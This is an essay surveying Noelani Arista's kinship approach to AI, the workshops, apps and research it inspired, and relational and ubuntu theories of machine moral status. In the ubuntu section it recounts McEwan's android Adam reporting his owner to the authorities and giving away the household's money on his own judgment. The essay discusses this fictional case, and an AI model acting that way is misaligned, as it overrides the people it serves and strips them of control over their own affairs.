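# Influence and critiques of Noelani Arista's kinship approach to AI

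## What does the kinship approach propose, and which part is Arista's?

The kinship approach to artificial intelligence (AI) is the proposal that communities give AI systems a place in their circle of relationships, with duties on both sides. Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, four Indigenous scholars and artists, put it forward in *Making Kin with the Machines* in July 2018. They drew on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to argue that people should treat these systems with respect and reciprocity, instead of using them as tools or, worse, as slaves.

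The approach is based on relationality, the view that relationships make beings, knowledge and duties what they are, so that nobody starts out as an isolated individual. It also relies on Indigenous protocol, a community's rules for the right way to begin, conduct and limit a relationship or the sharing of knowledge. People who call a machine kin accept that they owe it something, so the approach bears on moral status, which a being has if its treatment matters for its own sake. It also bears on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers, users or society intend, because the authors ask whose assumptions go into the machines.

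Arista is a Hawaiian historian, born in Honolulu, who directs the Indigenous Studies Program at McGill University in Montreal. According to her McGill staff profile, *Noelani Arista*, she works on Hawaiian law and governance, Hawaiian-language archives and the organisation of traditional knowledge. Much of her work concerns the early nineteenth century, when writing and print reached the islands, and their arrival shapes how she thinks about computers.

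### A reply to Joi Ito

In November 2017 Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, published *Resisting Reduction*, a manifesto against the Singularity, the idea that AI will improve exponentially until it surpasses humanity. It offered natural ecosystems as a better model for AI, and an essay contest followed. According to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which came out of later workshops, Arista and Lewis had been discussing Hawaiian ways of thinking about technology for some time when Arista forwarded him the call for entries and suggested they respond. The workshop biographies in IP-AI's *Organizers* list the resulting essay among ten award winners, and MIT Press reprinted it in 2021.

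Ito's own argument, in the version of *Designing our Complex Future with Machines* on his website, starts with currencies. He observes that living things trade many kinds of molecule, that the output of one process feeds another, and that no single currency controls the exchange. Modern societies, by contrast, accumulate money and power, and he compares companies that grow without limit to cancers. He sees the same habit in believers in the Singularity, who suppose that a computer with enough power can simulate and control the world. Ito replies that people are part of the systems they try to control. He therefore proposes "extended intelligence", a system that joins humans and machines, and wants designers to prefer humility to control. Success would mean flourishing, which he defines by vigour and health rather than scale or power.

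Lewis and colleagues accept the interconnection but object that Ito still puts human flourishing first. Their main evidence is a line in which he praises the IEEE, an engineers' association, for drafting AI guidelines around human well-being. They call his extended intelligence "doggedly narrow".

The charge that Ito's outlook is "human-centred" is only partly fair. In that line he was contrasting human well-being with economic impact, and he ends by hoping that people will flourish in harmony with nature. The authors' criticism is better supported when it comes to machines, because Ito describes them as parts that augment larger systems and names no duty that anyone owes to them.

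The "circle of relationships" fills that gap. Lewis and colleagues would admit newcomers ranging from small programs that run in the background of a network to robot dogs and, eventually, AI with general intelligence. They base the relationship on the work of the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who described respect as two attitudes. People discipline themselves to act responsibly toward other forms of life, and they seek covenants with them on terms agreeable to both. Lewis and colleagues use the first attitude to explain why thinking about AI needs more variety, and the second to guide how they plan the relationship.

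They also argue from history, in which scientists and preachers once declared Indigenous people non-human. They have seen that when people find excuses for treating the human-like as slaves, the habit debases every human relation it touches, "even that of the supposed master". This argument requires only that people who practise domination on one kind of thing get used to it, not that machines have an inner life.

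The authors also say that no single Indigenous theory of knowledge exists, that none of them speaks for a community, and that they welcome correction from elders. They do not know whether frameworks tied to particular places can become general guidelines for AI, but they think it is necessary to try.

The essay's introduction and conclusion are written as "we", and each of the three sections between them is written in the first person by a numbered author. Arista is the second name in the byline and "Author 2" in the text. Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, builds on *wahkohtowin*, the Cree circle of kinship in which all things have a place. He suggests that Indigenous people develop their own AI and programming languages, though he reports that friends at his dinner table mostly opposed making AI kin. Kite, who is Oglala Lakota, builds on *wakȟáŋ*, that which cannot be understood, and traces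 the relationship with AI back to the stones and mines that supply its materials.

### Hāloa: the long breath

Arista's section takes its title from a *moʻolelo*, a word that covers both history and story. In it, Wākea, the expanse of the sky, had a sacred child with his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani, who generates the stars. The child, Hāloa, was stillborn. Kalo (taro), the staple food of Hawaiians, grew from his body in the earth. A second child took the dead brother's name. The elder Hāloa fed the younger and, through him, every generation since, and Arista calls him the living breath of his people.

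Kalo is thus an elder brother as well as a crop, and the relation carries duties. For example, Arista notes that Hawaiians still avoid arguing at a meal when poi, which is made from pounded kalo, is on the table. She says such practices keep relations correct between people, their land and their food.

Arista applies the kalo story to AI by analogy. She describes such stories as an "operating code" for Hawaiian ideas of time and relationship, because each generation joins its own *ʻike* (knowledge) to that of the people before it. She writes that people can draw on this knowledge for models of relations with AI. Kalo is kin by descent in the story, but her section gives AI no equivalent genealogy. The analogy extends only to how people behave toward whatever sustains a community.

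Arista calls AI ʻĀIna, a play on "AI" and *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land. She suggests that people should treat AI as they would treat all that nourishes and supports them. The wordplay is serious, since she describes layered meaning, or *kaona*, as the normal way Pacific peoples think. The list of publications in Shekon Neechie's *Noelani M. Arista* includes a 2010 article on kaona as a historian's method. But land has fed Hawaiians for centuries, while Arista herself doubts a few paragraphs later whether AI nourishes anyone beyond its owners. ʻĀIna therefore makes better sense as a description of what AI ought to become than of what it was in 2018.

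Arista's test for a good relationship is *pono*, which she glosses as correct, harmonious, balanced and beneficial. It is both an ethical stance and a measure that covers land and people together. She argues that it makes no sense to reduce pono to "a measure of one" or to rank an individual's benefit above the relationships around them. By this standard, an AI system that served its user well would still fail if it damaged the community or the land. The standard also covers future generations, since chiefs and counsellors who sought pono deliberated for the generations after them as well as their own.

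Arista has a precedent for applying an old concept to a new situation. In 1843 King Kauikeaouli, Kamehameha III, marked the restoration of Hawaiian rule by declaring that righteousness (pono) perpetuates the life of the land. She also uses pono to answer Ito. She writes that what he calls flourishing is not new to Hawaiians, because they already judge correct behaviour by it. Her section is less helpful on conflict. She gives no procedure for cases where one group gains and another loses, or where providing something people need harms the land.

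Arista also applies the concept of *mana*, which can mean power, life force or prestige, and which passes between the parties in a good relationship. She asks what kind of mana people might accord to AI. In her account, people now imagine AI as a tool or slave, and it increases the mana and wealth of its developers. She argues that this one-sided arrangement upsets the balance between humans and AI and among humans, and threatens the earth's capacity to sustain them. This is the most concrete criticism in her section, and a reader can accept it without believing that a machine can hold mana, because other people lose out to the developers either way. The co-written conclusion also uses the term, accusing believers in the Singularity of harnessing AI's mana for their own tribe first.

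The last concept is *aloha*, which Arista presents as a moral discipline. Tourism has reduced the word to "love, hello and goodbye", and in 2015 she began a Facebook project, "365 Days of Aloha", to restore its lost meanings. She planned to post one word a day to gradually show the regard, intimacy, respect, affection and passion that aloha contains. Definitions proved insufficient, so she added recordings, images, chants and hula to show the words in context, imagining that she was "training a virtual audience". She also asked readers to correct her mistranslations and other mistakes.

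That last habit is the discipline Hawaiians call *aʻo aku aʻo mai*, teaching and learning in both directions, which Arista also practises with her students. She concludes that humans are not above learning from new things such as AI, and this is almost the only place where she says what AI might contribute to the relationship. Everywhere else the duties fall on people, who are to share power, judge by the health of the whole, and accept correction. Her section therefore treats reciprocity unevenly, giving a full account of human conduct but only hinting at what a machine could give back or be answerable for.

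### After 2018: archives, data and control

Arista did not develop that hint. Her essay for the March 2019 workshops on Indigenous protocol and AI, *I ka wā ma mua, ka wā ma hope* (roughly, the past secures the future), begins from ancestral knowledge and how to carry it into digital form. She writes that, as a historian, she studies how Hawaiian intellectuals trained their memories to hold long chants, prayers, laws and histories, and how they secured this knowledge when writing arrived. They worked under *kapu*, a regime of restriction. She wants to do as they did and protect knowledge from shallow copies, because digital media let people spread and "share" inexact versions fast enough to damage its foundations. She adds that island communities might also set limits on overdevelopment.

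In a footnote to the same essay, Arista explains why she hesitates over the word "data". She holds that nobody can reduce chant, law and story, which an engineer may see as data, to something impersonal, "unmediated by relationships". People composed them, taught them and are now responsible for them. On this view, a developer who copies the text into a training set and leaves those people out has taken only part of the chant, law or story. Arista is plainly using the relational reasoning of 2018, but she now applies it to the material that goes into the machine and does not return to the question of whether the machine is a relative.

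Her chapter in the 2020 position paper comes closest to commenting directly on the earlier claim. She recalls the suggestion that relationality between humans and AI could be a first step toward Indigenous ethical codes for AI, but says that she and her colleagues would be remiss to argue this while neglecting relations within their own communities. The pressing task, in her view, is to build good relations between developers, engineers and the people who keep knowledge. She still writes of "making kin with the machines" as part of an Indigenous future, but she now treats repairing human relationships as a necessary accompaniment, and calls this repair the most difficult work ahead.

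The workshops seem to have strengthened the tendency. Arista told the University of Hawaiʻi in 2020 that the conversations had transformed her work as a historian, because she now thought about how to build the archives' "future digital bodies" and where Hawaiian knowledge would go next.

By December 2022, Arista had brought sovereignty to the foreground. In Marketplace's radio interview *What we can learn from an Indigenous approach to AI* (2022), she told Kimberly Adams that she and her colleagues want to keep the sovereignty of their knowledges intact as technology changes. She wants computers to serve Hawaiians as writing and print did. Hawaiians, she explained, used both to strengthen chant and dance and kept all of them going, though historians tend to assume that writing replaced oral tradition as a form of progress. She complained that the smart devices families buy now develop children's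 abilities in colonial languages while parents are trying to bring Hawaiian back into the home.

When Adams asked for an example of technology with a kinship-centred approach, Arista described virtual reality in Anishinaabe and Māori, and an immersive film by Chris Kahunahana that lets the viewer sit in the shadow of the mountain Mauna Kea while clouds, rain and stars pass over. In each case the technology helps a person relate to a language or a place. Later she proposed an AI with a "chatty personality" for practising a language. Learners could make mistakes with it privately and without shame, and gain the courage to speak with other people. The idea is kind and practical, but it is hard to distinguish from using AI as a tool, and she did not say what the learner might owe the program.

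In the same interview, Arista said she had just finished editing an essay on data sovereignty. It was published as "Maoli Intelligence: Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Futurity", chapter 14 of Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection on how different cultures picture intelligent machines. The publisher has not made the chapter free to read, so this account relies on her radio remarks. She said the essay argues against the assumption that settlers have technology while Native people belong to the past. She sees the past as a presence that makes the future possible, so she regards history and technology as inseparable. *Maoli* can mean both "human" and "Native Hawaiian", so the title seems to refer to the intelligence of people, whereas ʻĀIna was a name for the machine.

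Indigenous data sovereignty usually means the authority of Indigenous peoples over data about their communities, lands and knowledge. Arista uses the term somewhat differently. In the 2020 chapter, she says she is concerned less with legality than with gaining recognition for Hawaiian knowledge, and the money and institutional support that would let Hawaiians interpret and build on it. A community could have full legal rights over its archive and still lack people able to read it. Her remedy in the Marketplace interview was to recruit Indigenous doctoral students in computer science who would work face to face with communities.

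Arista raised the question of control from the start, in the passage on mana, where she asked who grows rich and powerful through AI. Her later writing is still about kinship as well as control, but the relatives are now the ancestors who left their words, the elders and students who keep those words, and the land the words describe. AI is a channel between them. Stanford Law School's biography, *Noelani Arista*, says that she studies the ethical rules "governing relationships to ʻike" (knowledge).

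Arista has left one part of the approach largely undeveloped, the idea that an AI system might itself be kin. She has not withdrawn the idea in any of these writings, and an edited radio interview is weak evidence that she changed her mind. But her support for treating a chatbot as a relative comes mainly from a few pages from 2018, which cover how people should behave without settling what the chatbot is.

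## How have AI ethics and design researchers used it?

The essay's authors and the people they invited to join them have done most of the work that builds on it. Their proposal was the subject of two workshops in 2019 and a position paper in 2020, and since 2023 it has contributed to a six-year research programme. Outside this group, editors and universities have reprinted and recommended the essay, but that is little evidence that anyone designs differently because of it.

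### The workshops and the position paper

According to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, Arista suggested Angie Abdilla and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones as collaborators, and they planned the first workshop with Lewis. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) provided most of the money. Thirty-five people from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific accepted invitations, among them engineers, artists, language keepers and philosophers. The organisers wanted an Indigenous majority so that participants could start from their own communities' concerns. They also knew that outsiders often pick out the parts of Indigenous knowledge that suit them.

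Participants followed protocol at the meeting as well as discussing it. The first day, in March 2019, opened with an *ʻawa* (kava) ceremony. Participants agreed to keep the audio recordings for internal use, and to review the paper before publication so that they could keep some knowledge among themselves. Thirteen of them returned in late May for an eight-day residency, where they wrote most of the drafts and built a prototype.

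Workshop participants treated the essay's central claim as an open question, asking whether AI systems should have a place in the circle of relationships and, if so, how people would bring them in. In the notes from the first day, one line equates thanking a system with thanking a relative. Others say that AI need not be a person, or call it a medium like painting or dance, and one entry raises the concern that elders might end up talking only to non-human surrogates. Anishinaabe participants offered a middle position, the *oskabewis*, a respected and unobtrusive helper at ceremonies, to whom people owe something in return. This may be the workshops' most useful addition to the 2018 proposal, because a community can have duties toward a helper without agreeing that the helper is family.

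The position paper contains fourteen contributions, including poems, stories and software notes. Its seven design guidelines come closest to a joint statement. They ask developers to:

- work in partnership with particular communities;
- design for the ways humans and non-humans depend on each other;
- answer first to the community a system serves;
- base the governance of AI on Indigenous protocols;
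- recognise that all computing carries a culture;
- judge the whole system ethically, from the extraction of its materials to their return to the earth;
- respect the community's authority over its data.

Only two of the seven guidelines depend much on the kinship approach. The second places AI systems in the circle of relationships but lets each community decide their status there, and the fourth refers to "the use, role and rights of AI entities". A developer could follow the other five while treating the software as a tool. This makes the guidelines easier for outsiders to adopt, but it also makes adopting them weak evidence of accepting AI as kin.

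The paper's introduction quotes Arista's Hawaiian argument about pono to explain why the group met in Hawaiʻi, but the guidelines do not mention pono, mana or ʻĀIna. Arista would probably not object, since she told the University of Hawaiʻi that "there is no one-size fits all indigeneity". But the guidelines lose the single standard that pono gave her for people and land together, because they list several good aims and, by design, do not rank them.

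Alongside the essay, the working group names a 2017 paper that Abdilla co-wrote, on Aboriginal knowledge and robotics, as a starting point. One chapter, by the Māori language scholar Hēmi Whaanga, does not cite the essay. He asks whether AI will be a revolution for Indigenous peoples or their new coloniser, and he worries about the loss of languages and of control over knowledge.

### Hua Kiʻi: a dictionary in a phone

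The group turned one of its ideas into Hua Kiʻi, a working web app that gives the Hawaiian word for an object the user photographs. Its name is the kind of wordplay Arista values. *Hua* can mean a word, a fruit or a seed, and *kiʻi* can mean an image or to pick. The name thus compares the language to ripe fruit that will fall and go to waste if nobody picks it.

Six people built it in a week. Caroline Running Wolf, who is Crow, managed the project. Michael Running Wolf (Northern Cheyenne), Joel Davison (Gadigal and Dunghutti) and Caleb Moses (Māori) did the engineering, while Arista and Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai, a Hawaiian graduate student, provided the language expertise. In their chapter, "Indigenous Protocols in Action", Caroline Running Wolf and Arista explain how protocol shaped the work. The team considered Crow, Gadigal and Northern Cheyenne, but began with Hawaiian out of respect for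 their hosts. Arista and Nāhuewai took part as equals from the first discussion to the demonstration film. They were used to being "consultants" on other projects, which too often meant certifying other people's work as traditional.

The app uses a ready-made image recogniser to assign the photograph one of 90 English labels, then looks up the matching Hawaiian word in a table and shows the result. Moses filled much of the table from an online dictionary, and Arista and Nāhuewai corrected the errors and supplied missing words.

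Some labels were hard to translate. Hawaiian had no word for "ski," so someone would have to invent one, and it had several for "backpack." When the two Hawaiians could not agree on difficult words, they asked on social media. Speakers from Maui and Hawaiʻi island preferred one set of terms for a backpack, while those from Oʻahu and Kauaʻi preferred another. Arista saw this as the beginning of a dictionary that would record regional differences.

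In her own chapter, Arista cites an estimate that fewer than 300 native speakers of Hawaiian remain, and says that the Hawaiian of the immersion schools differs markedly from that of the elders who taught her twenty years earlier. An app that gave one official word for everything could speed up the loss of such differences. The team therefore planned a button for users to suggest another term and say where people use it, which would have built Arista's habit of inviting correction into the software.

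The engineers acknowledged that, for lack of time and data, they could not avoid building "an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian". The recogniser could identify a fire hydrant, but nobody had trained it on things that matter in Hawaiian life. The team used icons for the instructions to keep English out of sight. Protocol had therefore changed who made the decisions and how they chose the words, but not the categories the recogniser used.

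Hua Kiʻi's makers say they independently arrived at a technical strategy similar to that of an existing Māori app, Kupu. They took the similarity as encouraging evidence that Indigenous communities can build such tools. The similarity also suggests that the architecture owes little to the kinship approach. Running Wolf and Arista do not list the 2018 essay in their references. They take their values of respect, reciprocity and relationality from Cora Weber-Pillwax, as quoted by the Cree scholar Shawn Wilson in a book on Indigenous research methods. The essay influenced Hua Kiʻi through the workshops and Arista herself.

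None of the chapters on the app treats it as a relative. Arista raises the opposite possibility, asking whether computer memory will replace experts and elders and so displace the relationships through which people cared for knowledge.

Michael Running Wolf's contribution, "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", develops the risk further in a comic story about the assistant the team hoped to build one day. Kuanoʻo guides an American tourist around a Hawaiʻi that has regained its independence. She charges him for speaking English, monitors his "friendliness score", and remarks that a thank-you would be appreciated. He learns some manners, but under threat of a fine and deportation. The story is a useful warning that a machine can force people to act respectfully even if they feel no respect.

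Hua Kiʻi had a modest influence. Arista told the University of Hawaiʻi that she was most proud of the prototyping group, which had "actually produced" an application. UBC Language Sciences' *Hua Ki’i* (2021) advertised a talk by Arista and four of the app's other makers. The code published as *Hua Ki'i static website version for ICLDC 2021* lets other communities copy the app and replace the Hawaiian words with their own. This is useful to a small language programme, although the instructions explain only how to change the words, not the recogniser.

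### Designs that ask something of the user

Three other chapters of the position paper go further toward kinship, though none describes a finished machine.

Michelle Lee Brown, a Basque scholar who helped to organise the workshops, outlines a virtual-reality world in which an AI takes the form of an elder eel, because eels have long been central to coastal Basque life. The eel teaches only in Basque and only at the proper time. If a player calls it under the wrong moon or in the wrong season, it shakes its head, clicks goodbye and leaves. The player must also ask to end a lesson, and the eel decides whether this is proper. If a player quits without asking, the eel may stay away next time, and the player must then rebuild the relationship.

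Brown's eel can refuse, and the person then has to adjust. Arista's 2018 section barely sketched this role for the machine. A programmer wrote the rules for these refusals, and the eel gains nothing when a player behaves well. But the design would train people in restraint, which is all the essay's argument about the habits of masters requires. However, a learner with twenty free minutes during the wrong phase of the moon might get annoyed and go back to an ordinary language app.

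Hua Kiʻi began with existing phones and concentrated on the language inside them, whereas Kite starts with the stones and metals that go into a machine. Her chapter, "How to Build Anything Ethically", written in discussion with Corey Stover, Melita Stover Janis and Scott Benesiinaabandan, uses the steps for building a Lakota sweat lodge as a guide to making computer hardware in a "Good Way", and ends with questions for the maker to ask at each step. The chapter develops her Lakota section of the essay and shows how much the kinship approach would demand of designers who applied it consistently, since they could not begin with an off-the-shelf device and add respect later.

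Of the essayists, Ashley Cordes, a member of the Coquille tribe, treats AI most literally as a party to the relationship. She proposes that her community combine AI with blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to manage its affairs, and considers what it would mean to take AI seriously as non-human kin, including what an AI might need. Davidson, writing for CIFAR, quotes Lewis as saying that people should treat these systems with respect "and teach them to treat us with respect".

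### Abundant Intelligences

The largest project to build on the essay is Abundant Intelligences, which Lewis directs with Whaanga. *Indigenous-Led AI*, from the Canadian research council SSHRC, reports a grant of more than $22 million and a starting team of 37 people. According to its own account, the programme runs from March 2023 to February 2029, with 48 researchers at 13 universities and institutes and eight community organisations in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. That account lists no role for Arista, who is linked to the programme through her part in the essay and the workshops.

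In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) argue that AI has a problem with its theory of knowledge rather than with its ethics. Their main example is a well-known definition by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Lewis and his co-authors say this definition treats intelligence as the property of a separate individual and overlooks the culture, land and relationships that determine which actions count as intelligent.

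They also trace the definition to a 1994 public statement on intelligence that ranked racial groups by IQ. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of the rankings, but it does not show that Legg and Hutter's definition is wrong. The point about relationships is stronger and does not depend on that history. An irrigation system that meets every yield target may still be acting stupidly if the targets ignore what the soil can sustain.

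The paper extends the 2018 essay considerably, turning relationality from a guide to how people should relate to AI into a theory of what intelligence is. It quotes the essay on dialogue with non-human kin, but most of its practical aims concern Indigenous control over technology, training, and better tools for languages and land. It acknowledges that some critics want less computing altogether, and replies that staying out would leave the design of AI to those who already dominate it.

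The programme works through local groups called pods. One pod works with Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories, another with Māori language and data, and a third with Lakota art and dreams. The Hawaiʻi pod makes the clearest use of Arista's thinking. Lewis and colleagues write that its plan to use soil health as a model for Indigenous AI arose among scholars of Hawaiʻi from the proposition of ʻĀIna, and they cite the 2018 essay for it. The pod wants to build tools that combine Hawaiian knowledge of a landscape's history with Western soil data to help people decide how to care for the land. Two people who attended the 2019 workshops, Jason Leigh and Kari Noe, also co-direct the host laboratory, according to University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *UH part of $17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge*.

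The pod has changed Arista's idea. She suggested treating AI as people treat the land that feeds them. In the soil project, the reciprocal relationship is between people and soil, and AI supports it from outside. This is arguably an improvement, because it avoids the question of what a machine can receive and leaves her standard of pono intact, since someone can check whether the soil has recovered. But a sceptic could fairly call the AI a good tool, and the pod's work does not require anyone to call it kin.

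The programme's method also raises a problem that Arista had identified. After researchers have listened to a community and imagined a system with it, they must "formalize" the knowledge, which means turning it into a structure that a computer can process. Arista had warned against reducing chant and story to data without the people responsible for them. The programme's answer is to keep knowledge holders involved at every stage and let communities specify how others may use their knowledge. This addresses authority over the knowledge, but the researchers do not claim to have settled whether a chant keeps its meaning in machine-readable form. The most serious risk they list is that the two kinds of knowledge may prove too difficult to integrate.

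### More cited than built?

The essay is the first chapter of *Against Reduction* (2021), by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, an MIT Press collection with an introduction by the robot ethicist Kate Darling. The next chapters cover subjects such as design justice and noncommunicable disease, so the book presents the kinship approach to designers as one of several alternatives to reductive thinking about machines. The University of Ottawa's *Designing ethical AI through Indigenous centred approaches* recommends both the essay and the position paper. The University of Waikato's *Indigenous AI* lists the position paper alongside a 2025 systematic review of research on Indigenous peoples and AI by Maneesha Perera and colleagues. The field has clearly grown if there is enough research for a systematic review, but a shared reading list does not show that the essay caused the growth.

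One could object that people cite the kinship approach more often than they build with it. Arista's own examples partly support this objection. The virtual-reality works she described to Marketplace can bring a person closer to a place, but they don't give the viewer any obligation to the headset.

Defenders can answer that protocol matters before the software runs, when a team decides whose language to use, who may correct it and what should stay private, and that critics are looking for kinship in the wrong part of the project. Hua Kiʻi is good evidence for this. Its makers worked differently from the teams Arista and Nāhuewai had known, and they treated the disagreement over "backpack" as information worth keeping, where another team might have just picked one word.

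This answer makes the kinship approach hard to distinguish from any careful collaboration with a community. Brown's eel suggests a stricter test: whether the finished system requires anything of its user that an ordinary tool would not. Hua Kiʻi fails this test, while the eel would pass, though Brown's chapter presents only a design for it.

Abundant Intelligences still has time to produce a better answer. Its schedule emphasises shared visions of the future in the third and fourth years and technical problems in the last two, which begin in March 2027.

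## How does it compare with Ubuntu and other relational views of AI's moral status?

The kinship approach considers what people might owe a machine by starting with their relationship to it, whereas most philosophers start with what the machine is like. Other writers also start with relationships, some drawing on European philosophy and some on ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition in which one becomes a person through relationships with other persons. Few of them cite the kinship essay, so most of this debate bears on similar views and only occasionally on the essay itself.

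### Properties first, or relationships first?

Two philosophers of technology, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set out the properties view as a three-step argument:

1. A certain property is sufficient for moral status.
2. This being has that property.
3. Therefore this being has moral status.

The basis usually proposed for moral status is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. If a dog can suffer, how we treat it matters for the dog's own sake, and the same would hold for an AI system that could suffer. This view has the advantage that moral status doesn't depend on who is judging it, so a stranger has as much reason as the owner not to kick the dog.

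Both premises are open to doubt when applied to AI. Philosophers disagree about which property counts, and even about how to define a given property. Barrow (2022) gives the example of autonomy in *Thinking unwise*. On one definition, a system is autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction. On another, it must also perceive its environment and learn from experience. The second premise is doubtful because there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything.

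Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that people first meet another being and respond to it, and only afterwards "find" the property that seems to justify their response. They see moral status as coming from the relationship and from the being's role in social life. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that meeting another person creates an ethical demand before one knows anything about them, and extends the idea to animals and machines. Coeckelbergh emphasizes language more. In his view, calling something "just a machine" already gives it a place, and a community helps create a thing's moral status by declaring that it has one.

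Critics reply that relationships still depend on a thing's properties, because people bond more easily with a robot that has a face and a voice than with a router. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accept that properties matter, but only as they appear to people within a relationship.

That is a reasonable account of how people come to care about things, but it doesn't show whether they are right to. Slaveholders also decided first and found properties to justify their decision afterwards. Their justifications were wrong partly because they were false, since the people they enslaved could reason and suffer as well as anyone. That criticism is hard to make without some facts about what a being is like that don't depend on anyone's relationship to it.

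### Kin are more than whoever one meets

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh cite the kinship essay in one sentence, as an example of the Indigenous thought that Gunkel used in a 2023 book. They also list Indigenous thinking among the traditions their approach needs more dialogue with.

The two approaches are alike in that neither requires a machine to pass a test before anyone may relate to it. In her part of the essay, Kite says she is "not making an argument about which entities qualify as relations", or about which are intelligent enough to deserve a relationship. She writes that these questions become irrelevant in Lakota thought.

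Kite's reason is almost the opposite of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's. They put ethics before any account of what a being is, whereas she starts with such an account. She says people must first know that non-humans are beings with spirits, which come from elsewhere and which humans can draw out but not create. She considers "interiority" (mind, soul or consciousness) as a possible condition for entering a relationship, but in Lakota thought rocks, weather and weapons have interiority, so the condition would exclude very little. Her position is close to a properties view in which nearly everything qualifies, though she leaves open whether machines already contain spirits.

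The duties also have a different source. Barrow quotes Gunkel's remark that "anything might take on a face", meaning that any being might make a moral claim on the person who meets it. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, describe kin networks "anchored in specific territories, genealogies, and protocols", where kin are always related to someone in particular and there is a right way to become kin.

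Kite's example is the *huŋká*, a Lakota ceremony for making human relatives. In the account she quotes, anyone who wants to take part should first consider whether he can provide the feasts, and should then give away everything he owns. She treats this generosity as a model for relations with all beings. Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, whether Cree people would accept AI into the circle of kinship. Goulet immediately began discussing how they would address it. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. Goulet would accept one himself, but he added that people treat a baby giraffe and a baby grandchild differently.

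The kinship approach is stricter than Gunkel's relational view, although the phrase "making kin" can sound more welcoming. Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot has had the kind of encounter that interests Gunkel, but kinship also requires a ceremony, a decision about what to call the newcomer, and the agreement of the rest of the family.

This strictness creates a particular difficulty for AI, because a language model has no homeland and no ancestors in the ordinary sense. The essayists acknowledge part of the problem when they ask how people can fit websites, virtual worlds and intelligent machines into territories they know by living on them, but they do not answer the question.

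### Two accounts from ubuntu

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, use ubuntu to argue that a robot could be a person. They use the term broadly, drawing on Akan and Yoruba thought as well as southern African sources. In the tradition they describe, a human being becomes a person gradually, by joining a community and behaving well in it, and some never do.

Their main example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021). Klara is an "artificial friend" bought as a companion for a sick girl, Josie. Josie's mother has lost one child and secretly plans for Klara to take Josie's place if Josie dies. Klara eventually decides that she would have failed, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her.

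Jecker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Klara, who is loyal and kind and fills her role in the household well, and to whom the family grows close. They hold that the capacity to commune with others and social virtues such as loyalty and generosity are each necessary for personhood and together sufficient. They therefore consider Klara a person because she has both, whether or not she feels anything.

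Jecker and colleagues contrast her with Adam, the android in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019). Adam is sentient and reasons better than his owners, a couple named Charlie and Miranda. He reports Miranda for lying in court to convict the man who raped her friend, and he gives away the money the couple depend on. Miranda goes to prison, and Charlie smashes Adam's head with a hammer. Jecker and colleagues conclude that Adam is not a person, though utilitarians and followers of Kant would probably say he is. They still condemn the hammer blow because they accept the Bulsa people's view that anything in a relationship with a human being deserves some respect.

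Jecker and colleagues' verdict on Adam is the weakest part of their case. He failed to fit in largely because he was honest and told the truth about a crime. A standard that makes personhood depend on fitting in will favour agreeable machines over honest ones. They do say that a robot which helped its human friends commit terrible crimes would not count as a person, but that does not help a robot that fails to fit in because it exposed a crime.

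Coeckelbergh (2022), in *The Ubuntu Robot*, asks about a robot's role in a community and says little about what people owe the robot. He observes that Western designers build companion robots for individuals, often lonely ones. An ubuntu robot might have identical hardware, but it would take its goals from the group, learn how the group does things, and help people as members of it. Coeckelbergh thinks the West needs such ideas more than Africa does, and he warns that a Western author who borrows them may romanticise or appropriate them.

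Neither ubuntu paper discusses the kinship essay, and the two are in some tension over Klara. Coeckelbergh expects that communities which already provide companionship would be unlikely to accept companion robots. Klara is such a robot, a product that waits in a shop for a child to choose her. On his account, she looks like a symptom of the individualism that ubuntu opposes, while Jecker and colleagues present her as a model person. Both views could be right, since building Klara may be a mistake and mistreating her once she exists may also be wrong.

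### Klara in the junkyard

At the end of the novel, the manager of Klara's old shop comes across her in a junkyard. This is a harder test for each view than her years with Josie, because nobody needs her any more. The conclusions below are inferences from each view.

| View | What people owe Klara now | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Properties view (sentience) | Full consideration if she can suffer, otherwise nothing for her own sake | Her nature has not changed since she left the house |
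| Gunkel and Coeckelbergh | A response from whoever meets her, but it is unclear what the family still owes | Status comes from relationships and social roles, and hers have mostly lapsed |
| Jecker and colleagues | The respect due to a person, though less than a human would receive | She joined a human community and served it well |
| Kinship approach | Continued care as a relative, and a proper end for her materials | Kin remain kin after they stop being useful |

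The kinship verdict is the least certain, since the essay came out three years before the novel, but a detail in Pechawis's section supports it. In Cree, things are either animate or inanimate, and certain toys are inanimate until a child plays with them, so Klara might change category when Josie outgrows her. Pechawis adds that neither category is better and that the circle of kinship includes everything in both, so Klara would still belong. Kite's concern with the stones and mines that a machine comes from also suggests that somebody should care where Klara's parts go.

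If the essay is read strictly, so that kinship requires protocol, Klara may not have been anyone's kin, because Josie's family bought her and never formally took her in. They would then owe her only the general respect that the essay calls for toward all beings.

Duties can also fade under Ubuntu. Jecker and colleagues cite the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti's view that duties to ancestors last as long as the ancestors keep some tie to the community. The manager tells Klara that she has often thought of her, so Klara still has at least one tie.

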